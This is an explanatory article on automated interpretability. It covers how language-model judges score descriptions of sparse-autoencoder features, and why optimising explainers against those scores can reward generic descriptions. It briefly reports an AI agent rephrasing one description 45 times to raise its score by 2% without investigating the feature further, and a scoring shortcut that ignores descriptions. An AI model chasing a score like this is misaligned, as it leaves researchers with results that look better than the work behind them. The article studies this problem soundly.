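# Generic explanations that score well: how optimising an explainer against a judge can fail

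## How does an automatic score judge an explanation of a feature?

In automated interpretability, one language model, the explainer, describes in ordinary words what the internal parts of another language model respond to. The descriptions are short, such as "plural nouns", but a project may need hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to check. Instead, a language model uses each description to predict where the described part will be active, and the description is scored on how accurate the predictions are. Researchers use these scores to compare methods, discard bad descriptions and sometimes improve the explainer.

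McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, argued that improving an explainer this way will predictably make it drift towards descriptions that are true of many parts. Whether that argument holds depends a good deal on what the score measures.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Early interpretability researchers tried to understand the network one neuron (one number in the list) at a time, by collecting the texts on which that number was high and looking for what they had in common. Often the texts had nothing in common, because most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they are active in several unrelated contexts.

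The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the usual way around this. It is a small network with one hidden layer, and its training task is to take in a list of activations x and put out a copy, using only a few of its hidden units at a time. In symbols:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each z is a number. On any given token, almost every z is zero. A feature is a direction together with its z, and it is active on a token when its z is above zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) list averages of 30 to 66 active features per token, depending on the layer, for one set of SAEs with 131,000 features each. They also found that SAE features get clearly higher explanation scores than neurons.

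This training produces each feature as a numbered direction with no description, so somebody has to work out what it responds to. *DECODE* (2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical size of an SAE, and McCann puts the total for a whole model at between a hundred thousand and ten million. At five minutes a feature, one person would need about eleven working years for a single SAE at the top of the *DECODE* range. Automating this work is cheaper. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small and old model, would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 with earlier methods.

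### One feature, from texts to score

The loop of explaining and then scoring goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write and score a description for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and by OpenAI's own account the vast majority scored poorly. Other groups then applied the loop to SAE features. The version in general use today is delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released with their paper. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, call it the current standard. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features and their descriptions, runs a modified copy of delphi's predecessor.

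Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a real feature. They ran the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For this feature, the activating texts include "want to quickly circle back" and "will return to about its". The explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model) receives 40 such snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The prompt requires a short explanation and forbids lists of alternatives. For this feature, the explainer wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate a return or a reversal.

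The judge then gets this description and a few new snippets, some where the feature was active ("were forced to retreat") and some where it was not ("baritone Christopher Dylan"). It has no access to the activations. It returns a list such as [1,1,1,0,0], with one digit per snippet and 1 meaning "active". A program compares the list with the recorded activations, repeats this over many snippets, and calculates a score from the hits and misses.

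### What the judge sees and what it returns

The snippets-and-digits procedure is called detection, and it is one of several. They differ in what the judge has to do with the description.

*Simulation* is the original method of Bills and colleagues. The judge reads the description and a text, and returns a number for every token: how strongly it expects the feature to be active there. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p, taken over all tokens of all the test texts together:

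r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

The bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means no linear relation. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so doubling every one leaves r unchanged. The test texts are usually a mix of those that activate the feature most strongly and others picked at random. Simulation is expensive because the judge has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that the token-by-token version costs about $18,700 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B as judge, compared with $588 for detection.

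In *detection*, the judge receives whole texts with nothing marked and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. It doesn't have to identify the token responsible.

In *fuzzing*, the judge receives texts with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are on tokens where the feature was active in positive examples, and on other tokens in negative examples.

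Detection and fuzzing can give the same description very different scores. Paulo and colleagues report a feature with the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A judge shown a sentence with the word "is" marked can see that it is a linking verb. But nearly every English sentence has a linking verb, so the description barely helps the judge pick out which sentences activate the feature. Simulation can disagree with fuzzing too. A description about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the simulating judge had to guess which part of the address the feature was active on.

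In *generation* scoring, a language model reads the description and writes new texts to fit it (ten, in EleutherAI's version). The score is how many of these texts activate the feature when fed through the real network. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of descriptions failed to produce activating sentences, either because the writing model was weak or because the description left out some necessary context.

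Embedding scores skip the yes-or-no question and use a small retrieval model to measure how similar a text is to the description. Surprisal scores measure whether the description helps a language model predict a text. For intervention scores, researchers turn the feature up while the model is writing, then check whether the description has become easier to guess from the output. Only intervention scores test how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

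### Too broad, too narrow, and balanced accuracy

EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier, a rule that sorts texts into "active" and "not active". Take a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it matches every activating text but also many others. "The word stop after don't" is too narrow because it matches only activating texts but misses those with "won't".

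Two rates capture the two kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of activating texts on which the judge, going by the description, answers "active". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-activating texts on which it gives that same answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups:

BA = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Suppose the judge answers "active" on 90 of 100 activating texts and on 20 of 100 non-activating ones. Then the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.9, the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.2, and balanced accuracy is 0.85, compared with an average of 0.5 for coin-flipping.

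The averaging matters because the two groups often differ in size. EleutherAI's detection tests had 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones per feature. A judge that answered "active" every time would be right on 71% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Some researchers instead report AUC, the chance that a randomly picked activating text gets a higher rating than a randomly picked non-activating one. AUC requires graded answers from the judge, and guessing again scores 0.5.

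In one of Paulo and colleagues' test sets, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 when the judge was given a random description. They also asked people to rate how well descriptions fitted particular texts. The scores loosely tracked these ratings, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Scores differ in whether they penalise a description more for being too broad or too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that overly narrow descriptions do badly on detection and fuzzing, while ideal or slightly broad ones do well. Generation scoring favours slightly narrow descriptions over broad ones, because a broad description leads the writing model to produce texts that don't activate the feature.

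### How steady the scores are

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, say that this pipeline underlies most evaluations of how interpretable SAEs are, and they show how much a score can change when the feature stays the same. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description, for SAEs on two models. Average scores barely changed. On the smaller model, for example, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four quite different text collections. But the ten best-scoring features under one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best under another only about as much as chance would predict, for both simulation and detection. Detection was still the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable under every variation they tried.

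A high score may not require the description at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The site cuts its activating examples to 17-token windows around the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always the active one. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the judging.

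That comparison is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the site's code. If the marks on negative examples are placed at random instead, the rule's score falls to 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges'. Also, in the few cases where the rule was wrong, the judges' answers rarely matched it. So the judges were probably reading the descriptions, though the score alone can't establish that.

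### How a score becomes a target

So far, the score only measures descriptions that already exist. When a person or program starts keeping the high-scoring descriptions and dropping the rest, this creates selection pressure. People apply this pressure in several ways, some so routine that they hardly look like optimisation.

The mildest form of optimising against a judge is choosing a prompt by its scores. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of instructing the explainer, and ways of sampling examples for it, by their scores on a test set of about 500 features, which is ordinary engineering practice. But Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built an AI agent that could run experiments on a feature before describing it, noticed that as they repeatedly revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions came to resemble delphi's. They attributed this to what the scorer rewarded.

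A more direct method is to write several candidate descriptions of the same feature and keep the one that scores best. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried this with a simple script that ran through several explanation strategies, and it outscored both delphi and their agent. Each candidate can also be a revision of the last. Bills and colleagues used a version of this in 2023, when they had GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples and then revise its descriptions in light of the neuron's activations. On one feature, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent rephrased its description 45 times in a row, trying to gain 2%, without investigating the feature any further.

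Automatic scores can be used to filter a whole collection of explanations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, using SAE features as training material in one set of experiments. They generated descriptions for the first 20,000 features of each of three SAEs, had GPT-5 mini score them by detection, and kept only those that scored above 80%, about 15,000 per SAE. They then turned each remaining description into four yes-or-no questions, about 180,000 in all, and trained on those.

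This selection pressure is fairly weak, since three in four descriptions passed. The gains were also small and mixed, and Karvonen and colleagues left the SAE data out of their final training mixture, so the step had no effect on the finished system. But it is easy to copy, and a model trained on such data learns only from descriptions that a judge has already approved. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar cut-off to simulation scores, and a feature whose description scores below the threshold is not used to decide whether a machine wrote a text.

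Choosing prompts, picking the best of n and filtering all leave the explainer's own weights alone. Training changes them. In preference training, the explainer learns from pairs of descriptions, one marked as better than the other, and its weights shift so that it becomes more likely to write the better kind. *RewardExplainer* (2026) turns evaluation results into preferences of this sort, although what it explains are reward models (networks that grade a chatbot's answers), and not SAE features. In reinforcement learning the score itself is the reward: the explainer writes a description, the judge scores it, the weights move towards whatever scored well, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Paulo and colleagues name the training of explainers as one of the uses they have in mind for their scores. (Detection is not the only possible reward, and some explainers learn instead from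 how well a second model can rebuild the activation from their text.)

The general worry about all of these practices is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, arguing in a discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people quote in 1997.

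The law doesn't specify how a measure will fail. An explainer optimised to raise its detection score might in principle learn to write descriptions that are too narrow, too broad, or oddly worded in a way that happens to suit one judge. McCann claims more specifically that the descriptions will become generic, because many different features can share the same accurate description.

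## When does one description fit many features?

Suppose one feature is active on plural nouns in algebra textbooks, and another on plural nouns in any kind of text. The description "plural nouns" is true of both, because everything that activates either feature is a plural noun. But someone who had only the description couldn't tell which of the two features it was meant to describe.

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists accuracy and precision as separate virtues. An accurate explanation makes the observed data probable, while a precise one makes predictions narrow enough to rule out other possibilities. For example, the forecast "there will be some weather tomorrow" is always accurate but has no precision, because it is compatible with any weather.

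### Why an empty description can still be true

Denamganaï (2026) formalises the distinction in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. His definitions are for statements that describe a single activation, but they work equally well for features. He starts with a truth relation, the set of all pairs (feature, description) in which the description is true of the feature. Any given feature has many true descriptions, and a description can fit many features. The features that fit a description make up its extension, so a generic description is one with a large extension.

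Whatever a true description entails is also true. *SAEExplainer* gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. If that description is true, so are "third-person singular verbs", "verbs" and "words". The chain ends with Denamganaï's example of an empty statement, "the model is processing text", which is true of everything. A rule that rewarded descriptions only for being true would therefore give the empty statement full reward.

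*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that an existing method described this feature as "third-person singular verbs", and that texts written to fit this description failed to activate the feature. The paper classes the description as a hallucination. Strictly speaking, the description is true, since "Hates" is such a verb, but it is so broad that it's nearly useless.

To measure what the empty description lacks, Denamganaï defines informativeness:

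informativeness of c = −log μ(c)

Here μ(c) is the share of cases that the description c is true of. With base-2 logarithms, informativeness is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. A description true of everything has 0 bits, one true of half the cases has 1, and one true of an eighth has 3. The bits of independent claims add up, so a description that combines a claim true of one case in eight with an independent claim true of one in four is true of one in 32 and has 3 + 2 = 5 bits. In Denamganaï's terms, an explainer should give the most informative description that is still true.

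### Collision clusters and descriptive resolution

McCann works from the descriptions that features have actually received, and doesn't ask what else those descriptions might be true of. Each feature f in a collection has one description, E(f). The collision cluster of f is the set of features with exactly the same description:

C(f) = {g : E(g) = E(f)}

A feature always belongs to its own cluster, so a collision means a cluster of two or more.

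Descriptive resolution measures how much the descriptions narrow things down on average. Imagine that somebody picks a feature F at random from a collection of N and reveals only its description A. Before hearing the description, a listener is missing log₂ N bits of information about which feature it is. Afterwards the listener still has to choose among the n features with that description, which leaves log₂ n bits missing. Averaging this remainder over all the features gives the residual entropy, H(F|A), and the resolution is the difference:

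I(F;A) = log₂ N − H(F|A)

Take eight features with four descriptions between them:

| Description | Features with it | Chance of picking one | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 4 | 4/8 | 2 |
| plural animate nouns | 2 | 2/8 | 1 |
| "she" | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| dates | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |

The residual entropy is (4/8 × 2) + (2/8 × 1) = 1.25 bits. Identifying one feature in eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the resolution is 1.75 bits out of 3. The resolution would be 3 bits if every feature had its own description and 0 if all eight shared one. With four different descriptions, it can't exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits, even if the labeller uses them equally often.

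Resolution and informativeness agree when each description is true only of the features that carry it. The four descriptions above would then have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits of informativeness, and the average over the eight features would again be 1.75. But "plural nouns" is also true of the two features labelled "plural animate nouns". It is true of six features in eight, so its informativeness is only 0.42 bits, and the average drops to 1.46. The listener gets the full 1.75 bits only by knowing that the labeller would have written "animate" wherever it applied. McCann's measure can therefore make descriptions look more informative than their meaning alone justifies.

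### Polysemanticity and feature splitting

Collision resembles polysemanticity, a problem interpretability researchers already knew about, in which one feature responds to several distinct patterns. SAEs reduce polysemanticity but don't eliminate it, and *SAGE* (2025) faults explainers that write a single description in one pass for missing this. McCann calls collision the dual of polysemanticity because one description covers several features. A polysemantic feature needs several descriptions, or one with several parts, while a collision calls for narrower descriptions.

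An explainer that tries to cover two unrelated patterns with a single phrase may choose one broad enough to fit many other features. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find that automatic explanations tend to be overly broad and to ignore polysemanticity.

Feature splitting happens in the SAE itself. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a feature of the smaller one may break up into several narrower features. A feature for plural nouns might become three, covering plural nouns in algebra, in code and everywhere else. All three collide if the labeller describes each as "plural nouns", but not if it describes each one specifically. Features can also collide without splitting, for example when they come from different layers.

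### 722 features, 235 labels

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) released human-written labels for SAE features from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. McCann took 722 of these features and counted how often each label recurred.

The 722 features had only 235 different labels. Of these features, 593 (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other, and 291 (40.3%) belonged to a cluster of ten or more. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features (14%), followed by "plural animate nouns" with 36.

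Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to having to choose among seven equally likely features. About 1.6 of them are missing because there are only 235 labels, which can provide at most 7.88 bits. The other 1.2 are missing because the annotators used some labels much more than others.

McCann also reports a mean cluster size of 3.07, which understates the problem. That figure is an average over labels (722 divided by 235), so "plural nouns" counts once, the same as a label that appears on a single feature. The average over features, calculated from the cluster sizes McCann lists, is more than 20.

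Two of McCann's counts have problems. He starts with 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features and removes one duplicate, which should leave 746, but he doesn't account for 24 of these. This changes little, because even if all 24 had unique labels, 79% of features would still share a label with another feature. McCann also writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but his table's caption describes 18 combinations of a layer and a component. Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on three components of every Pythia layer, so a single layer can count three times, and the features may span well under 18 layers.

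### How the features were chosen

People wrote these labels without using a score to select them, so the collisions can't be evidence that optimisation makes descriptions generic. They show that collisions can be common without optimisation. McCann treats the human figures as a lower bound, reasoning that a quick automatic explainer should do worse than experts who had full activation data and as much time as they wanted.

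The features aren't a fair sample, which makes this less convincing. Marks and colleagues were looking for circuits, which are groups of features that together produce a model behaviour. They took pairs of sentences such as "The boy near the teacher has" and "The boys near the teacher have". For each feature, they estimated how much the model's choice of verb would change if the feature took its value from the other sentence, and they kept the features with the largest effects. The annotated circuits cover four variants of this subject-verb agreement task, a classifier that tells professors from nurses, and two behaviours found by a clustering algorithm (continuing a numbered sequence, and predicting "to" before a verb).

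A feature gets into an agreement circuit largely because it helps the model keep track of singular and plural, so we should expect to find many plural-noun features there.

McCann's list of the 15 most common labels fits this explanation. Thirteen of them are about singular and plural nouns or verbs. The other two are "she" and "he", as expected from the professor-and-nurse classifier, whose training data contained only male professors and female nurses. The thirteen number labels cover 307 features and account for about 2.1 of the 2.85 missing bits. Without those features, the labels would resolve roughly 86% of the bits needed to identify one of the remaining 415. This is only a rough correction, because removing the largest clusters would raise that percentage whatever they were about. But about 69% of the remaining features would still share a label. The way the features were chosen therefore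 explains much of the size of the effect, but the effect would probably exist without it.

The labels resolve 61.8% of the maximum for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia. McCann attributes the difference mostly to the Gemma features coming from the same conceptual region. One of Gemma's agreement circuits has 223 nodes, compared with 46 features in its circuit for the classifier.

The annotators' purpose affected the labels as well as the selection. Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary with the annotator and the task of interest. Someone studying how a model handles agreement cares more about whether a feature is active on plural nouns than about whether those nouns come from algebra. In a separate exercise, the team asked machine learning researchers to describe Pythia features without an agreement task in mind. These researchers often wrote down a topic, such as "text about politics",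 and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. They might have labelled the 101 features quite differently, with fewer collisions or different ones.

### What exact matching misses

McCann counts a collision only when two labels match character for character, so "promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) count as three clusters, although they seem to mean much the same thing. Merging them gives one cluster of 41 features. Requiring exact matches therefore makes the count too low, though the effect on the total is small (less than 0.1 bits).

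Counting exact repeats could fail completely for machine-written descriptions. The human labels average just under three words, so exact repeats are common. An explainer that writes a full sentence for each feature will rarely produce the same sentence twice, so the measured collision rate could be close to zero even if every description were generic. Counting collisions among such descriptions would require judging which ones mean the same thing. McCann acknowledges not having measured collisions in machine-written descriptions at scale.

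Some evidence suggests that these descriptions are often broad. Ma and colleagues make this complaint in general terms, and *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions but that turns out to be about the programming language Dart. This is one of two cases chosen to show the advantages of a new explainer, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. A broad description would also fit many features, but a collision occurs only if the explainer gives it to more than one of them.

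Features seem to end up with the same description more because labellers leave out detail than because there are too few possible labels. McCann expects these collisions everywhere because he thinks there are far fewer short descriptions than features. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since three words drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand can make a billion strings, a hundred times his upper figure of ten million features per model. Most of those strings are nonsense, but a labeller can always add "in algebra" or "as the object of a preposition".

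### Harmless and harmful collisions

A shared label is harmful only if the features are active on different texts and the label omits that difference. Language models carry information forward from one layer to the next, so the SAEs for several neighbouring layers might well each learn a plural-noun feature. If these features are active on exactly the same tokens, no description of when they are active could tell them apart. A shared label is harmless here because researchers already refer to features by layer and number.

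McCann mentions the distinction among his paper's limitations, calling the two cases "benign" and "pernicious", and leaves it for later work. Elsewhere he gives more weight to labels shared across layers. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers, and he argues, correctly, that the features involved must be distinct parts of the model. But if those features fire in the same pattern, they differ only in location, which doesn't belong in the label.

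McCann compared only the labels, not the activations, so we don't know how the 593 colliding features divide between the two kinds. Still, copies in different layers can't explain all the collisions. The 101 "plural nouns" features average more than five for each combination of layer and component. All ten "she" features come from one such combination, and so do all nine "he" features. Because SAE training rewards using few features at a time, ten features in one SAE are more likely to differ in some way than to be exact duplicates.

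The annotators sometimes recorded how features with the same label differ. Only 70 features, about a tenth of the total, have a free-text note, and 39 of these notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "mainly". The notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific and coding contexts, several languages, and nouns that are objects in prepositional phrases. Collisions like this are harmful because the shared label omits differences that the annotators saw.

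*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes what it calls feature sharding, a pattern that could produce harmful collisions on a larger scale. Two features add nearly the same direction to the model's activations, but on different texts. For example, instead of one feature for colour, an SAE might learn one for colour in gendered language and another for colour in a particular grammatical role. In one measured pair, the first feature was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. The label "colour" would correctly describe what both features add to the activations but would omit nearly everything about when they are active.

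Whether an omitted difference matters also depends on what the label is for. Marks and colleagues used their annotations to repair the professor-and-nurse classifier, which had learned to rely on gender. For Pythia, they inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the person's profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The repair required knowing that a feature was about gender, but not how one "she" feature differed from another.

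Shared labels are a bigger problem for other uses. If a researcher reports that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature to choose its verbs, McCann advises reading this as a claim about one of the 101 features with that label. Someone who wants to check the claim, or to change the model's behaviour by turning that feature up, has to know which feature it was.

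## Why can a generic description score as well as a specific one?

McCann starts from a proposition about detection scoring. He uses the term for any procedure in which a judge predicts from a description which texts activate a feature, and a formula such as accuracy or AUC compares the predictions with the recorded activations. The proposition is correct, but it compares two features that share a description. Determining whether a generic description can outscore a specific one requires comparing two descriptions of the same feature.

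### What the proposition proves

Take two features, f and g, and a set T of test texts. Suppose f and g are active on exactly the same texts in T and have the same description, so E(f) = E(g). Suppose also that the score S depends only on the description and on the record of which texts in T activate the feature. Then:

S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T)

The proposition holds because S receives the same two inputs for f as for g, and so gives the same output. McCann calls the proposition "trivial in form".

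The proposition's assumptions are strong. If T contained every possible text, the proposition would apply only to harmless collisions, which are between features that are always active together. It also doesn't depend on descriptions being generic, since the two scores would be equal even if the shared description were extremely specific or wrong.

The proposition matters more when T is a small sample. Suppose f is active on names of African rivers and g on names of rivers anywhere. If the only rivers in T are African, f and g are active on the same texts in T, and any description gets the same score for both. In practice, researchers build a separate test set for each feature, partly from texts that activate it, so the set for g would include the Danube and the Amazon. "Names of African rivers" would score badly on that set, but "names of rivers" would score well on both sets.

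McCann recognises that exact equality is rare and relies on an approximate version. He argues that features with the same label should have similar scores, because an expert wouldn't have given them the same label unless they were active on much the same texts. The judge sees the same description and the same texts for both features, so if it answers consistently, it gives the same verdicts. Their plain accuracies can then differ by at most the share of texts on which only one of the features is active. If that is 5 texts in 100, the gap is at most 0.05.

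But the overlap between features with the same label is an assumption, because McCann compared labels, not activations. The two "colour" features from the previous section would fit the same label but were almost never active together.

McCann correctly concludes from the proposition that a high score doesn't guarantee that a description identifies its feature. McCann also concludes that an explainer selected for such a score will tend to write descriptions that are true of the whole cluster, but this doesn't follow. If the generic and specific descriptions of a feature scored the same, selection would favour neither. The explainer would drift towards generic descriptions only if they scored higher at least some of the time.

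### Two descriptions of one feature

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a feature is active on names of African rivers, and the explainer is choosing between "names of rivers" and "names of African rivers".

Given the description "names of rivers", the judge answers "active" on 98% of texts that mention any river. Given "names of African rivers", it answers "active" on 90% of texts that mention an African river, and mistakenly on 8% of texts that mention some other river. It never answers "active" on a text that mentions no river, whichever description it is given.

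Let q be the share of the negatives (the non-activating test texts) that mention a river outside Africa. The false positive rate is then 0.98q for the generic description and 0.08q for the specific one, and the balanced accuracies are:

generic: (0.98 + 1 − 0.98q) / 2 = 0.99 − 0.49q

specific: (0.90 + 1 − 0.08q) / 2 = 0.95 − 0.04q

| Share of negatives with other rivers (q) | "names of rivers" | "names of African rivers" |
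|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| 1% | 0.985 | 0.950 |
| 8.9% | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| 50% | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.910 |

The generic description wins as long as q is below 0.08/0.90, or about 8.9%. The 0.08 is what the specific description loses on activating texts (98% minus 90%), and the 0.90 is what it gains on texts about other rivers (98% minus 8%). The same calculation works for any two descriptions that differ only on these two groups of texts:

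break-even share = (loss on activating texts) / (gain on neighbours' texts)

So the generic description scores higher only if the neighbours' texts are rare among the negatives and the specific description makes the judge miss some activating texts that it would catch with the generic one.

### Random texts rarely mention other rivers

EleutherAI's detection test uses 20 random non-activating texts per feature. If 1% of such texts mention a river outside Africa, there is an 82% chance (0.99^20) that none of the 20 mentions one. In that case, the word "African" can't help the judge on any text in the test.

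If one of the 20 texts mentions other rivers, the generic description still has the higher expected score, at 0.966 compared with 0.948 for the specific one. The specific description scores higher only if two or more of the texts mention other rivers, which happens in fewer than 2% of tests.

Using more random texts doesn't solve the problem, because the share q stays at about 1% however many texts there are. A larger sample only makes the generic description win more reliably.

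A generic description can score well because balanced accuracy counts false positives as a share of all the non-activating texts. For a rare feature, there are so many of these texts that even a large number of false positives is a small share. Suppose that one text in a thousand mentions an African river and about ten mention some other river. A judge using "names of rivers" would answer "active" on nearly eleven of the thousand and be right about one of them, so its precision (the share of its "active" answers that are correct) would be 9%. With "names of African rivers", the precision would be 53%, almost six times as high, yet this specific description has the lower balanced accuracy (0.950 against 0.985).

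### Specific claims give the judge more chances to err

Even when neighbours are rare, the generic description can beat the specific one only if the judge makes mistakes or the specific description misses some of what the feature responds to. Without either problem, both descriptions would have a true positive rate of 1. The generic one couldn't have a lower false positive rate, because it matches every text that the specific one matches, plus some others. So the specific description would win if the test included a neighbour's text, and tie otherwise.

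The generic description scores higher only when the judge misses more activating texts with the specific one. This is plausible for the rivers. Given a 32-token snippet about crossing the Ruvuma, a judge may work out from the context that the Ruvuma is a river without knowing that it flows through East Africa. Each further condition in a description requires another such judgement. If the judge correctly confirmed each condition 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept 95% of activating texts for a description with one condition, 90% for two and 86% for three.

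Some specific descriptions are easier to apply than generic ones. A judge checking film titles for the word "Hates" only has to find that word, whereas one checking for third-person singular verbs has to parse the grammar. McCann's proposition doesn't establish how often extra detail leads a judge to answer incorrectly, so that has to be measured.

The break-even share also depends on how good the judge is. Suppose a better judge, given the specific description, accepts 97% of texts about African rivers and only 2% of texts about other rivers. The break-even share then drops from 8.9% to about 1%, so with q at 1% the two descriptions would score almost the same.

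The explainer can also make mistakes, and some lower the score much more than others. Suppose the feature is active equally often on rivers in Africa and South America, but most of the snippets shown to the explainer were about Africa. With the original judge, "names of African rivers" now has a true positive rate of only 49% (the average of 90% and 8%), and its balanced accuracy falls to about 0.745. "Names of rivers" still gets about 0.985. When the snippets leave it unclear how narrow a feature is, a description that is too narrow can lower the score by about 0.25, while one that is too broad lowers it by only about 0.005.

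### The "don't stop" neuron and recall bias

Researchers noticed this imbalance well before McCann's paper. In OpenAI's 2023 project to describe GPT-2's neurons, Leo Gao found a neuron that responds to "stop" in phrases like "don't stop" and was the first on the team to notice that the descriptions were too broad. A description that covers every use of "stop" gets a high score for such a neuron, even though most uses don't activate it.

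EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as "biased toward recall" (the true positive rate). A simulating judge could predict activity on the word "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. EleutherAI considers its own detection and fuzzing scores biased in the same way, because randomly chosen negatives are a weak test of precision.

The correlation formula isn't what causes the bias. For a feature that is simply on or off, and on for only a small share of tokens, the Pearson correlation works out at roughly:

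r ≈ √(precision × recall)

Precision and recall count equally in the correlation r, but researchers calculate both on test texts that mix strongly activating texts with random ones. Suppose the test has ten activating uses of "stop", half after "don't" and half after "won't", and one stray "stop" in the random texts. Predicting activity on every "stop" gives a precision of 10/11 and a recall of 1, so r is about 0.95. Predicting it only after "don't" gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so r is about 0.71. If one "stop" in twenty activates the feature in ordinary text, the broad description would have a precision of 5% there and an r of about 0.22, while the narrow one would still get 0.71. The broad description scores higher on the test set because the set contains far too few ordinary uses of "stop".

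EleutherAI warns that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific. The river example suggests that this is because the more specific a feature is, the fewer texts there are that could show a description to be slightly too broad. If a feature is active on names of rivers in general, a description one step too broad might be "place names", and many random texts contain a place name. If a feature is active on rivers in Kenya, a description one step too broad is "names of African rivers", and a random sample would hardly ever include a text about an African river outside Kenya.

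*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly, treating each one as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts that fit the description and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. These error rates may not carry over to SAE features, which are easier to describe than neurons. But the results show that a description can score well in simulation and still be a poor guide to when a neuron is active.

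Ma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the choice of negatives. They used similarity to find negatives that resemble the activating sentences but don't activate the feature, instead of relying on random sentences. They report that these close negatives refute descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing interpretability methods. McCann credits them with formalising the recall bias in detection-style scoring. In the river example, choosing similar negatives raises q, which lowers the generic description's score far more than the specific one's.

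McCann separates collision from recall bias because recall bias concerns descriptions that match too many texts, while collision concerns descriptions that fit too many features. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also lists hard negatives and descriptive collision as different tests.

For harmful collisions, though, the two problems overlap almost completely. A description, as the judge applies it, matches one set of texts. If two features are active on different sets, the description must be wrong about some texts for at least one of them. "Plural nouns" may perfectly describe a feature that is active on all plural nouns, but it is too broad for one that is active on them only in algebra. Detection scoring can detect this kind of error in principle, but with random negatives it gives the error very little weight.

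### When a generic description does lose points

A generic description will score badly if the broader category is common in ordinary text, because random negatives will contain plenty of it. The linking-verb description in the opening section scored only 0.43 on detection for this reason. An empty description such as "the model is processing text" would match every negative and get 0.5.

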